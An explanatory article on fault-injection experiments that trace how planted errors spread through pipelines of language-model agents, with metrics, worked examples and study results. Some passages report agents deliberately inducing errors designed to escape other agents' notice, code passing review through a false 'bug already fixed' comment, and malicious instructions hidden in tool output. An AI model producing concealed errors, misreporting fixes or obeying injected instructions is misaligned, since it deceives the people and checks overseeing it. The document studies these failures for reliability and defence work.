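# Measuring how far an injected error spreads through a pipeline of language-model agents before it is caught

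## What does a propagation experiment measure?

A propagation experiment measures what happens to an error inside a chain of AI agents. The experimenter plants an error with a known right answer, runs the chain, and counts how many later agents adopted the error. The experimenter also checks whether anything flagged the error and whether it was still there at the end. Engineers have tested ordinary software this way for decades, but the method is much newer for chains of language models. Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary, so each measurement needs a precise definition.

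A language-model agent is a large language model (a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next) together with software that lets it call tools, keep some form of memory and exchange messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations, defines an agent in roughly these terms and distinguishes it from a workflow, where a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance. Many of the chains in propagation experiments are closer to workflows, but the distinction matters little here because errors cascade through workflows too. A pipeline is a chain in which each agent works on what an earlier agent produced. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input, and one handoff is one hop.

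Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a typical pipeline for questions about company accounts, with four agents and three handoffs. A Researcher extracts figures from the reports that American listed companies file with their regulator. An Analyst computes yearly changes and ratios from the Researcher's text. A Writer turns the result into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks it.

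In Singh and Pawar's illustration, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst then reports a rise of 8.3%, the Writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the Reviewer approves a well-structured analysis. The Reviewer receives the Writer's text but no filing, so it can check only whether the text is internally consistent, which it is, because everything in it follows from the same false number.

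Reid and colleagues describe an error that would be easier to catch. In their hypothetical example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. None of the three saw the chart, but a tenfold jump would stand out against past orders, and Reid and colleagues list the ability to flag such a spike among the things to test in the procurement and planning agents. So an error can pass because the later agent lacks the information to catch it, or because it has the information but doesn't use it. A count of how far the error spread doesn't distinguish these cases, even though the Boeing pipeline needs access to the filing and the factory pipeline needs a sanity check.

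### The steps of an experiment

A propagation experiment begins with an error that a scorer can recognise. Singh and Pawar took 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of financial questions with expert-annotated answers from real filings, and altered 346 figures in the Researcher's output. The correct version of each figure was on record, so a program could later look for the false one.

The experiment also needs clean runs, which use the same tasks and configuration but have no planted error. Without them, failures that the pipeline would have produced anyway look like effects of the injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied lost, delayed and garbled messages between agents in more than 29,000 executions. Its clean runs went through the same interception software as the faulty ones, with the software set to change nothing, so that any difference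 between the two groups comes from the fault rather than the software.

The experimenter then injects the error and checks that it arrived. Zhou and colleagues compared each message as sent with the message as delivered, and if a run ended before the planned injection, they marked the fault as not applied. Without these checks, an error that never reached the second agent would count as one the agent resisted, making the pipeline look more robust than it is.

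After that, the pipeline runs to its end even if something flags the error on the way, because stopping at the first flag would hide how far the error would have spread. A circuit breaker is a rule that stops some or all of the pipeline when a warning signal crosses a threshold. Testing one therefore requires separate runs to compare with runs in which nothing intervenes.

The experimenter scores every agent's output, not just the final answer. In *MAS-FIRE*, a framework for injecting faults into multi-agent systems, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of reporting only how often the whole system completes its task. A success rate cannot distinguish a system that withstood the fault from one that got a lucky retry. The experimenter also logs whether anything flagged the error and, if so, the hop where it was first flagged.

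### What the measures count

Reach is a count of adoptions, so adoption has to be defined first. In *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent adopts a false claim if its output logically entails the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold if the claim were removed from what the agent had read. A Writer that repeats the $71.2 billion figure has adopted the error. So has a Writer that drops the figure and reports only that costs rose sharply, if nothing else in its input supports that. An agent that quotes the figure in order to reject it has only mentioned it, and Xie and colleagues don't count such cases.

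Reach is the number of downstream agents that adopt the error in one run. An agent is downstream if it receives the output of the agent where the error entered, either directly or through other agents. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for failures in multi-agent systems, uses a closely related measure called "cascade radius", which is the number of later pipeline stages that an early error corrupts. In a five-stage chain with the error at stage 1, the largest cascade radius the paper allows for is 3, whereas the maximum reach is 4 because every agent after the first counts. A mean reach of 2.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the maximum. Chen and colleagues also had a single Claude agent work through all the stages in turn, so their figures describe stages of one agent's work more than separate agents handing work to each other.

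Survival is the share of injected errors still present in the final output. Detection means that an agent, a check or a person flags the error as wrong, whether or not anyone then stops or corrects it. Time-to-detection is the distance from the injection to the first flag, measured in hops, steps or clock time. It is undefined for runs in which nothing flags the error.

Reid and colleagues propose planting the "105K" error in a simulation of the factory, showing a human supply-chain manager the resulting plans, and measuring the "time to discovery", which is how long the manager takes to trace the crisis back to the one wrong number. This differs from time-to-detection because a manager may see at once that the truck bookings are absurd but still need hours to trace the problem to the forecast.

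An injected error can disappear without being detected, so detection and survival are different measurements. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline with no checks, 60.7% of the injected errors survived. Their scoring program could find 96.8% of the errors at the start (the rest were false figures whose units it could not match), so about 36% disappeared along the way. Agents may have corrected some of them. Others were presumably lost in summarising, since a Writer limited to 500 words leaves out figures, including false ones. Errors lost for lack of space are not evidence that the pipeline resists errors.

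An error can also be detected and still survive. In another condition, Singh and Pawar placed a check after the Reviewer, where it could flag a false figure but no agent remained to correct it, and 58.4% of the errors survived. Even in the middle of a pipeline, detecting an error does not guarantee that it is repaired. When Singh and Pawar put checks at the handoffs, the checks intervened 266 times. In 87 of those cases, the false number was gone but the next agent failed to carry over the correction, so the figure was missing from the report. These cases count as successes when the measure is survival, but not for a reader who needs the figure.

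Zhou and colleagues found a similarly loose link between spread and task failure in a larger experiment, which injected communication faults rather than false claims. Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 89.4% had a recorded consequence further down the pipeline and 80.2% ended in a failed task. In 1,457 runs, the task succeeded despite a recorded consequence. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% had produced no immediate sign of trouble.

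The overall amount of error can also fall along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) scored the factual inconsistency of each agent's output in chains of three agents, and the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. This counts against assuming that a longer chain must increase error. But the score measures the amount of false content in an output, so it can fall even when one particular false claim reaches the last agent. To find out what happens to a single error, an experimenter has to inject it and follow it through the chain.

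### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment on a chain of five agents, the experimenter injects one error into the output of agent 1 in each of 100 runs. A monitor logs detections without stopping the run.

| Agent | Runs in which it adopts the error | Adoption rate where the previous agent passed the error on | First detections at the handoff into this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 0.80 | 30 |
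| 3 | 64 | 0.80 | 10 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.875 | 5 |
| 5 | 54 | 0.96 | 0 |

Mean reach is the total number of adoptions divided by the number of runs, which here is (80 + 64 + 56 + 54) / 100 = 2.54 out of a possible 4. If agent 5 writes the final output, and the error appears there only when agent 5 adopts it, survival is 54%.

The third column comes from dividing each count by the one above it: 64/80 is 0.80, 56/64 is 0.875, and 54/56 is about 0.96. This assumes that an agent adopts the error only when the agent just before it did. But agent 3 might quote the false figure in a footnote without relying on it, and agent 4 might then build on the footnote. If 3 of agent 4's 56 adoptions happened this way, its true adoption rate in runs where agent 3 adopted the error would be 53/64, or about 0.83, and the table's 0.875 would be too high. Finding such cases requires the record of each run, because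 the column totals include them with the other adoptions.

Where the rule holds, the totals determine how the runs divide. The error gets nowhere in 20 runs, stops after one agent in 16, after two in 8 and after three in 2, and gets through all four in the remaining 54. Few runs come close to the mean reach of 2.54, because errors in this pipeline mostly either stop early or go all the way. Another pipeline could have the same mean with nearly every error stopping after two or three agents, and its owner would want to focus their effort elsewhere.

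The monitor flags 30 errors at the first hop, 10 at the second and 5 at the third, and never flags the other 55. The average time-to-detection over the flagged runs is (30 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 5 × 3) / 45, or 1.44 hops. This average makes detection look quick because it leaves out the 55 runs in which the monitor missed the error.

An agent can adopt an error even after a monitor has detected it. The monitor flagged 30 errors at the handoff into agent 2, but agent 2 declined to adopt the error in only 20 runs, so it adopted a flagged error in at least 10 runs. This can happen because the monitor only writes to a log, which agent 2 does not read.

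The totals don't show how many of the 45 flagged errors are among the 54 that survived to the final output. The number that reached the final output without a warning could be anywhere from 9, if all the flagged errors survived, to 54, if none did. That is a wide range for anyone who has to decide whether to trust the pipeline. The type of detector gives some guidance. Flags from a silent monitor cannot change the course of a run, so a fair share of flagged errors will probably survive. If the agents themselves raise the flags, an agent that calls a figure wrong will probably also refuse to use it, so flagged errors will tend not to survive. The experimenter can avoid this guesswork by reporting, for each run, both whether the error was flagged and whether it survived.

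### Where the method comes from

Propagation experiments use fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose at a chosen place because waiting for it to occur naturally would take too long or cost too much. Zhou and colleagues describe the method's history. Early tools imitated hardware faults in processors and memory. Later tools disrupted input and output operations, and then the messages between the services that make up a large web application. Companies also began injecting faults into live systems, a practice called "chaos engineering".

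The direct ancestor of the adoption rates in the table is a measure called error permeability, which Hiller, Jhumka and Suri (2001), in *An approach for analysing the propagation of data errors in software*, introduced for programs built from modules. For input *i* and output *k* of a module, it is the conditional probability

P(*i*, *k*) = Pr(error in output *k* | error in input *i*).

To estimate the probability that an error in the input makes the output wrong, an experimenter injects distinct errors into the input, one per run, and divides the number of runs with a wrong output by the number of errors injected. Hiller and colleagues identified wrong outputs by comparing them with a "Golden Run", a recording of the same program with no injection and the forerunner of the clean run.

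Their test case was the control software of a system that brakes aircraft on short runways and carriers. They flipped single bits in 16-bit input signals at ten different moments in each of 25 test landings, which makes 4,000 injections per signal. The measured permeabilities ranged from 0 to 1. Multiplying them along a path gives the path's weight. One path from the sensor that counts the turns of the cable drum to the register that sets the brake valve had four steps, with permeabilities of 0.480, 0.477, 0.884 and 0.860, so its weight was about 0.17. In the invented chain, the same calculation, 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.875 × 0.96, gives the 54% survival.

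Hiller and colleagues, however, injected errors at the inputs of each module separately. In the invented chain, as in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the error enters once near the top, so a later agent receives only errors that got past every earlier agent. Agent 5's rate of 0.96 is based on 56 such runs. The rate may be high because agent 5 accepts errors too readily, or because the errors that reach it are plausible enough that any agent would accept them. Injecting fresh errors directly into agent 5's input would help distinguish these explanations.

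In *EPIC*, the 2004 journal version, Hiller, Jhumka and Suri explain that permeability is a conditional probability, so it neither depends on nor reveals how often errors occur in real use. It does depend on the module's workload and the type of error. The same must hold for agents, so an adoption rate describes an agent doing a certain kind of task with a certain kind of error, not the agent alone. Hiller and colleagues add that a permeability of zero does not prove that no damage occurred, since the error may remain in the module's internal state without showing in its output. Similarly, a language-model agent could leave a false figure out of its report but keep it in a memory that it consults for the next job.

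The Golden Run transfers worst to language-model pipelines. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2017), in *IPA*, point out that the comparison works well for deterministic programs but can mislead for others, such as the multithreaded programs they were writing about, because two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to any error. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two clean runs of the same pipeline will seldom match, and very few differences in wording signal an error. Jia and colleagues note that conventional software faults tend to show up as crashes, exceptions or timeouts, while an agent with a false premise carries on writing fluent text. A scorer therefore has to judge what the text claims and compare rates over many runs, whereas the older method could compare two traces line by line.

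Singh and Pawar's results give a rough measure of how much survival rates vary by chance, which matters when interpreting small differences. Survival was 2.3 percentage points lower with a check after the last agent than with no check, and the quality scores of the two sets of reports differed by 0.28 on a five-point scale. The check cannot have caused either difference, because it ran too late to change the report.

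## How is a known error put into the pipeline, and how does that choice affect the result?

An experimenter can plant the same false figure at several points in a pipeline, and the choice of point affects which checks can catch it. The false $71.2 billion in Singh and Pawar's Boeing example could enter through the user's question, the filing that the Researcher retrieves, the Researcher's instructions, its finished text, the message that carries this text to the Analyst, or a memory that all four agents share. The final report might contain the same mistake in every case, but a pipeline that catches the figure at one point may miss it at another.

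### Six points of entry

An error in the task input imitates a user who gives wrong facts or asks for the wrong thing. If the question states the $71.2 billion figure, a Reviewer that compares the report with the question will find that they match. In MAS-FIRE, Jia and colleagues corrupt the user's request either by adding a requirement that contradicts another one (for example, orders over $100 get a 10% discount, but no discount may exceed $5) or by replacing a precise request with a vague one. Checking the work against a faulty request cannot correct the request, so the pipeline needs a way to ask the user or consult an outside source.

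An error injected into a tool or retrieval result simulates an out-of-date database, a changed interface or a search that returns the wrong document. The agent that receives it can still do its own job correctly, in which case a check that its text matches the tool's output will pass. Unlike a timeout or a refused request, a false value in the right format comes with no error code, so it doesn't trigger ordinary error handling.

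Rewriting an agent's instructions imitates a badly configured agent, or one from a careless or malicious supplier. This undermines the agent's checks on its own work, because it follows the same instructions when it checks. If the experimenter rewrites the Reviewer's instructions, the pipeline also loses its final check. The experimenter also has less control over the injected error, because the agent determines which errors it makes and may make none.

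Editing an agent's finished output imitates a hallucination (a fluent false statement) or a calculation error. Singh and Pawar planted their false figures this way. The edit comes after any checks the agent ran while writing, so the method tests only later agents and gates. Scoring is easier because the experimenter knows exactly which words are wrong. But an edited figure can clash with the surrounding sentences, which may make it easier to notice than an error the agent made itself and then reasoned from.

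Altering a message in transit imitates a network or software failure that loses, truncates, delays or garbles it. To the next agent in a one-way chain, a garbled message looks the same as an edit to the sender's output. But the sender's record is still correct, so an audit of what each agent wrote would find nothing wrong. Any other agent that received the original message could also contradict the garbled copy.

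A false entry in shared memory simulates a bad record in a store that several agents consult. Agents read the store directly, so the entry bypasses gates at the handoffs and may persist into the next task. Jia and colleagues test memory by deleting parts of the conversation history or compressing it too far, so their results cover missing information and don't show how far a false entry would spread.

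### One agent or every agent

If all four agents read a question that contains the false $71.2 billion, the Analyst, Writer and Reviewer may all repeat it without relying on another agent's work. That would look like the maximum reach of 3. If the figure enters only the Researcher's output, the others can get it only through a handoff. An experiment on spread between agents therefore has to give the error to one agent and keep it out of everything else the others read. An error in a shared input instead tests whether any agent has an independent source and uses it.

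Agents that query the same corrupted database also share an input, as do agents that run on the same damaged model. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes experiments that flip two bits in one of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and leave the damage in place for the whole run. Such a fault would reach every agent in a pipeline at once if they all used the same copy of the model.

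Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks through three layouts, and their results show how much a fault's effect depends on whether it reaches one path or all of them. In the sequential layout, a Planner instructs a Worker, which gathers evidence and passes it through a Verifier to a final Decision agent. The flat layout keeps this chain and adds a direct branch from the Worker to the Decision agent. In the hierarchical layout, a Supervisor delegates the task to the Worker and judges the evidence that comes back.

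When the experimenters dropped the message carrying the Worker's evidence, the flat layout succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one, because the direct branch still carried a clean copy of the evidence. When they dropped an earlier message, both branches lacked the same information, and the difference between the layouts was below 0.7 percentage points.

A smaller test, with 18 runs per condition, added protection that rejects bad evidence and fetches it again. When only the first evidence handoff was corrupted, the protected sequential pipeline succeeded in all 18 runs and the unprotected version in none. When the replacement evidence was corrupted too, the protected pipeline failed in all 18. The flat pipeline still succeeded in that case, but it failed every run once all the evidence paths were corrupted. The design guarantees some of this contrast, because the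 direct branch receives the text from before the interception. The test shows when redundancy can help, but it doesn't measure how often real faults would leave one path clean.

### Rewriting an agent or rewriting its messages

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) directly compared two of these injection points in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They describe the work, which first circulated in 2024, as the first study of how a team's structure affects its resilience to a faulty member.

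The first method, AutoTransform, corrupts an agent's profile (its standing instructions). A language model reads the profile, works out the agent's task, lists errors that the other agents would be unlikely to notice, and rewrites the profile so that the agent makes them. The second method, AutoInject, leaves the profile unchanged and corrupts the agent's messages. Its two settings are *P*<sub>m</sub>, the probability that a message is faulty, and *P*<sub>e</sub>, the share of lines or sentences in a faulty message that are wrong. By default, every message is faulty and a fifth of its lines are wrong.

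Huang and colleagues applied both methods to six existing multi-agent systems, with one faulty agent in each. The tasks were coding, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging the quality of text. Two systems were linear, with one-way communication; two were flat, with agents talking back and forth as equals; and two were hierarchical, with some agents judging or directing others. The table gives the average loss for each structure, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

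| Structure | AutoTransform, GPT-3.5 | AutoInject, GPT-3.5 | AutoTransform, GPT-4o | AutoInject, GPT-4o | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.4 | 17.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

The paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems. Those are relative losses with GPT-3.5 alone, so they don't conflict with the 5.5 points.

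The ranking is the same for both models and both methods, but hierarchy may not be the cause. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same subtask. A linear pipeline with two independent coders might have done as well. The scores also measure only how much the error damaged the final result, not how many agents adopted it.

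The effect of the injection method depended on the strength of the model. AutoInject lowered scores by about the same amount with both models, an average of 12.1 points with GPT-3.5 and 11.3 with GPT-4o. AutoTransform lowered them by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make hidden errors. GPT-3.5 often failed to make them. When Huang and colleagues asked it for errors in 20% of code lines, it averaged 1.56%, and when they asked for 40%, it averaged 9.49%, with one run above 90%. The requested rate is therefore a poor measure of how much error the other agents faced.

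More wrong lines in a faulty message did not always do more harm. On coding tasks with GPT-3.5, the six systems averaged 64.7 without injected errors. With a fifth of the messages faulty, the average fell to 60.6 when 20% of the lines in those messages were wrong and to 53.1 at 40%, but it was 53.8 at 60%. Huang and colleagues suggest that other agents notice a badly damaged message and ask for a correction. When every message was faulty, the average fell from about 39 to 30 to 23 as the share of wrong lines rose, presumably because AutoInject corrupted the corrections as well.

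The kind of error also mattered. Code that ran but did the wrong thing lowered the average to about 39, while syntax errors, which models and compilers spot more easily, lowered it to about 48. In another example, wrong code got past the other agents once a comment in it claimed the bug was already fixed.

Injected errors sometimes improved the result. In one coding task, AutoInject added a second bug to a program that already had one. The other agent noticed the new bug and asked for a fix, which removed both bugs.

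The faulty agent's position also affected the score. In MetaGPT, a system modelled on a software company, the coding score was 50.0 without errors, 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who sets the engineer's task.

Huang and colleagues also undid most of the damage by instructing agents to challenge each other's work and adding an inspector that read and corrected every message. One linear system's coding score under AutoTransform rose from 43.3 to 75.0, close to its 76.2 without errors. Later researchers have tested more kinds of fault, recorded what happens at each step instead of only the final score, and matched tasks more closely across layouts.

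### Fifteen faults in three systems

MAS-FIRE has the widest range of these experiments. Its faults include lost history and malformed tool calls as well as false claims.

| Injection mechanism | Fault family | Fault types |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt modification | Configuration | Role ambiguity, blind trust |
| Prompt modification | Instruction | Logic conflict, ambiguity |
| Response rewriting | Planning | Inexecutable plan, critical information loss |
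| Response rewriting | Memory | Memory loss, context length violation |
| Response rewriting | Reasoning | Hallucination |
| Response rewriting | Action | Wrong tool, wrong parameter value, malformed parameter |
| Message routing | Communication | Message cycle, message storm, broadcast amplification |

Role ambiguity gives one agent conflicting jobs, such as developer and tester. Blind trust is an instruction to accept another agent's output as true. The three communication faults return a message to its sender, deliver it many times, or send it to agents that have no use for it. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, writes the corrupted text for faults that depend on meaning, such as hallucination. Simple programs introduce faults of form, such as a missing bracket.

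Jia and colleagues tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT attempted 164 coding problems. Table-Critic, which has a judge that checks each answer and sends faulty ones back for refinement, answered 400 questions about tables. Camel, a pair of agents in the roles of user and assistant, attempted 251 online shopping tasks. The main measure was a robustness score, the share of the tasks a system solved without the fault that it still solved with the fault.

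Communication faults did the least harm. Jia and colleagues could inject them only into MetaGPT, which kept more than 93% of its successes because its software filters out duplicates and loops before any agent reads them. MetaGPT and Table-Critic also recovered from most action faults, since a failed tool call returns an error message and the system tries again.

Critical information loss reduced Camel to about 67%, while MetaGPT stayed above 90% because its agents could find the missing details in a shared pool of messages. This is the study's best evidence that shared memory can repair errors as well as spread them.

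Faults in the content of the work hurt MetaGPT much more. Given a plan that couldn't be executed, it kept 55.9% of its successes with GPT-5 and 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3. With a hallucination, it kept 45.3% and 23.3%, respectively. Table-Critic, which judges and refines in a loop, stayed above 89% under planning faults. Contradictory or vague requests left MetaGPT with at most 13.7%. They also hurt Table-Critic, which kept between 16.7% and 40.5%, since its judge can catch a bad answer but can't tell what the user originally wanted.

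Jia and colleagues attribute much of the difference between systems to architecture, which is plausible, but each system also did a different kind of task. MetaGPT's scores might be low partly because one bad step can easily ruin a computer program. Huang and colleagues also found coding the most fragile of their four tasks. Zhou and colleagues' design is better for testing the effect of architecture because it runs the same tasks in all three layouts.

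When the systems responded to an action fault, they always fixed the faulty call, yet their final task success rate could be as low as about 61%. By the time an agent repairs a call, the fault may already have made it lose context or affected a later step.

The most surprising result came from blind trust in Table-Critic. The system kept 70.61% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.32% with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the stronger model on every clean test. Based on the clean success rates, that is about 221 of 313 tasks for DeepSeek-V3 and 22 of 348 for GPT-5. Jia and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

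The experimenters combined two injections. They told the judge to trust the answering agent without verification and put errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 followed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway. Jia and colleagues report that the judge accepted the faulty reasoning in about 93.68% of GPT-5's failed cases. That number is exactly 100 minus 6.32, so it may be the overall failure rate rather than a separate count.

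The reversal therefore concerns obedience to a bad instruction. It doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at noticing errors when asked to look for them, and in MetaGPT it resisted hallucinations better than DeepSeek-V3 did. Separate runs with only the corrupted instruction, only the false reasoning, both, and neither would show how much each contributes. The reversal didn't appear in MetaGPT or Camel, which blind trust reduced to zero. A weaker reversal occurred under role ambiguity, where Table-Critic kept 91.05% with DeepSeek-V3 and 79.31% with GPT-5. An experimenter who corrupts instructions should expect a capable model to carry them out, and Huang and colleagues' result with AutoTransform is consistent with this.

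### When a fault leaves a readable message

Zhou and colleagues' experiment on communication faults explains why some errors raise no alarm. It covered 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, the discussion site Reddit, software repair and office work, with three models. Among failures with complete detection records, they call a failure silent if the run continued without an immediate rejection or stop. The rate varied widely with the fault:

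| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Evidence message arrives with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence message arrives with altered meaning | 26.3% |
| An old evidence message arrives again | 10.0% |
| Request to the Worker never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence message never arrives, or misses its deadline | 0% |

A missing message usually leaves an agent waiting, which the software detects. If only part of a message is missing, the next agent still reads it as a message and continues. These partial messages alone produced 69.6% of the silent failures.

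Some of these failures are less serious than they sound, because for certain tasks Zhou and colleagues required the expected evidence to support the final result, as well as a correct answer. In one Reddit run, the Verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the run counted as a failure even though the final answer was right. A user who only wanted the answer might not consider that a failure, though an auditor might.

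The stage at which a fault was injected mattered as much as its type. In the website administration tasks, the experimenters dropped a message at one of three stages: the request for action, the result returned by the website, or the Worker's evidence. The figures below are success rates with one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Layout | Request lost | Website result lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
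| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The Worker queries the website repeatedly, so it often gets another result after losing one. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost a result, 82 received a later table from the website, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. If the pipeline loses the evidence after the Worker has finished, no agent queries the website again, and only the flat layout has another copy. In the Reddit, software and office tasks, agents did not look again, and no matched run succeeded after losing a request or a result.

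The ranking of faults by failure rate changed with the task. In the flat layout, altered meaning caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software runs, while missing content caused 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software runs to fail. A single score for "robustness to message faults" would not show these differences.

### Tool failures and bad data

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found a similar contrast between visible and invisible faults at the tool stage. Their software sits between an agent and its tools. It records every tool response in a clean run, then repeats the run from the recording with one response changed. If the agent makes calls that were not in the clean run, those go to the live tools. Until then, the changed response is the only difference in what the tools return.

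One study tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios. Tool-execution faults included timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and renamed fields. Data-quality faults included outdated values, contradictory values, answers to a different question, and empty results with no error message. Across the five configurations, the agents passed 184 of 200 tests with tool-execution faults but only 95 of 200 with data-quality faults. They also passed 184 of 200 security tests, which hid malicious instructions or false claims in the tools' output or descriptions.

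In one test, the task was to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion instead of a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five configurations still presented the old figure as current.

The effect of retries also depended on the type of error. For the weakest agent, based on Llama 3.3, automatic retries raised the pass count on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10. On outdated data, the count went from 4 to 3. Repeating a call helps if the tool failed temporarily, but a database that holds an old figure will return it again.

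Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and say that the findings from them should be treated as a hypothesis. They also tested single agents with one fault at a time, so they did not measure how errors spread between agents. But an agent that accepts an outdated value will pass it to the next agent as an ordinary fact, so outdated values are a good candidate for a propagation experiment.

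### The controls a design needs

The clean run should differ from the faulty run only in the injected error. AgentCheck's recordings come close to this for tools. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes another version, which gives a tool a wrong but validly formatted argument and compares the run with a paired clean run of the same task. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) has a null setting that changes nothing, and Zhou and colleagues' interception software also changes nothing in their clean runs.

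When a language model rewrites a message to insert an error, the rewording itself may cause some of the damage. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reworded tasks, reordered their requirements and added irrelevant details without changing the goal. In a small test with an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. A further control, rewriting the same message without making it false, would separate the effect of the rewording from that of the falsehood.

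When the agents' choices vary at random, each task needs more than one clean run. The robustness score in MAS-FIRE counts only tasks that the system solved in its clean run. If a system solves a task half the time, it may pass the clean run by luck and then fail the faulty run for reasons unrelated to the fault. This matters little for MetaGPT with GPT-5, which solved 99% of its clean tasks, but it could matter a lot for Camel, which solved at most 37.8%. Some of Camel's apparent loss under each fault may be due to chance, and a second set of clean runs, scored the same way as the faulty runs, would show how much.

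Repeating runs also helps researchers avoid reading too much into small differences. Mazumder and Lia report two sets of results for the Llama agent without any remedy, with totals of 77 and 72 out of 120. For server errors, the counts are 8 and 5 out of 10. They got identical results when they reran 36 scenarios, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Still, the discrepancy makes a change of two or three out of ten hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues ran every combination three times. The hardware-fault experiments used 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty runs per task.

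Where the software allows it, the experimenter should also fix the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Fixing the injector's seed reproduces the same schedule of faults, but it doesn't make the language model repeat its answers, so the experimenter still needs to do repeated runs with several seeds.

Every injection needs a log entry that records its place, time and content. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* writes one for each tool call. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that attaches the fault to the affected step in the run's trace, so a reader can see which agents acted afterwards.

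The log should also confirm that the error arrived. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, 318 of the 16,200 scheduled faults never reached their target, and they left those runs out of the analysis. The log should confirm the error's size too, because AutoTransform can miss its target size. The design should cover several error sizes, from a slight change to a glaring one, because testing only one would not reveal a plateau like the one in Huang and colleagues' coding results.

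The experimenter should record what each agent could see besides the injected error. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same injected fault and the same outcome even though only one gave the agent evidence against the error. An agent that repeats a false figure after reading the correct one has missed a chance to catch it. If the correct figure never appeared in anything the agent read, a more capable model might do no better.

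## How can one tell whether an agent adopted the error or only mentioned it?

Suppose an agent planning a trip to Barcelona writes, "the booking record says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". The agent has caught the error, but a program that searches its output for "Lisbon" will still count the error as having spread. A model judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) will do the same if it is told to flag any statement that conflicts with the facts. Either one would give the same score to an agent that had booked hotels in Lisbon.

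### Entailment and reliance

Under the test used by Xie and colleagues, an agent has adopted an error if its output entails the false claim or relies on it, which distinguishes the two agents. In their example of entailment, the false claim is that a project needs pandas-v2, a version of the pandas software library, and an agent writes "the dependency is pandas-v2". An agent that instead wrote code that runs only on that version, without naming it, would be relying on the claim. The sentence about Barcelona doesn't entail that the destination is Lisbon, and it doesn't rely on that claim either, because a plan for Barcelona would stand if nobody had mentioned Lisbon.

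A scorer can check entailment by reading the output. Reliance is harder because it depends on what the agent would have written otherwise.

To fit their model of how errors spread, Xie and colleagues used a much simpler measure. They planted a random codeword and marked an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword exactly. This detects only mentions, because a codeword has no meaning for an agent to believe or reject. It therefore measures how readily agents copy text from each other, but not how readily they accept a false claim.

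### Testing reliance by running the agent again

The direct test of reliance is to run the agent again on the same input with the false claim removed and see whether its conclusion changes. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. An upstream agent drafted an answer, and a downstream agent received the draft along with its own evidence, such as text passages or a database description. They ran the downstream agent without the draft, with the draft, and with a version of the draft whose conclusion they had reversed.

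The experiment covered five question sets and five downstream models. Gong and colleagues counted an agent as able to solve a question alone if it answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the draft. In 297 of 2,667 such cases (11.1%), the agent answered incorrectly after reading the draft.

A changed answer doesn't prove adoption, since a model may answer differently when run again. Gong and colleagues therefore compared agents that saw the draft with agents that had the same number of attempts but no draft. On database questions, GPT-4o-mini went from right to wrong 17 times with the draft and twice without it. In 77 of the 82 right-to-wrong changes they audited, the agent gave the draft's specific wrong answer. Random mistakes would be unlikely to match it that often.

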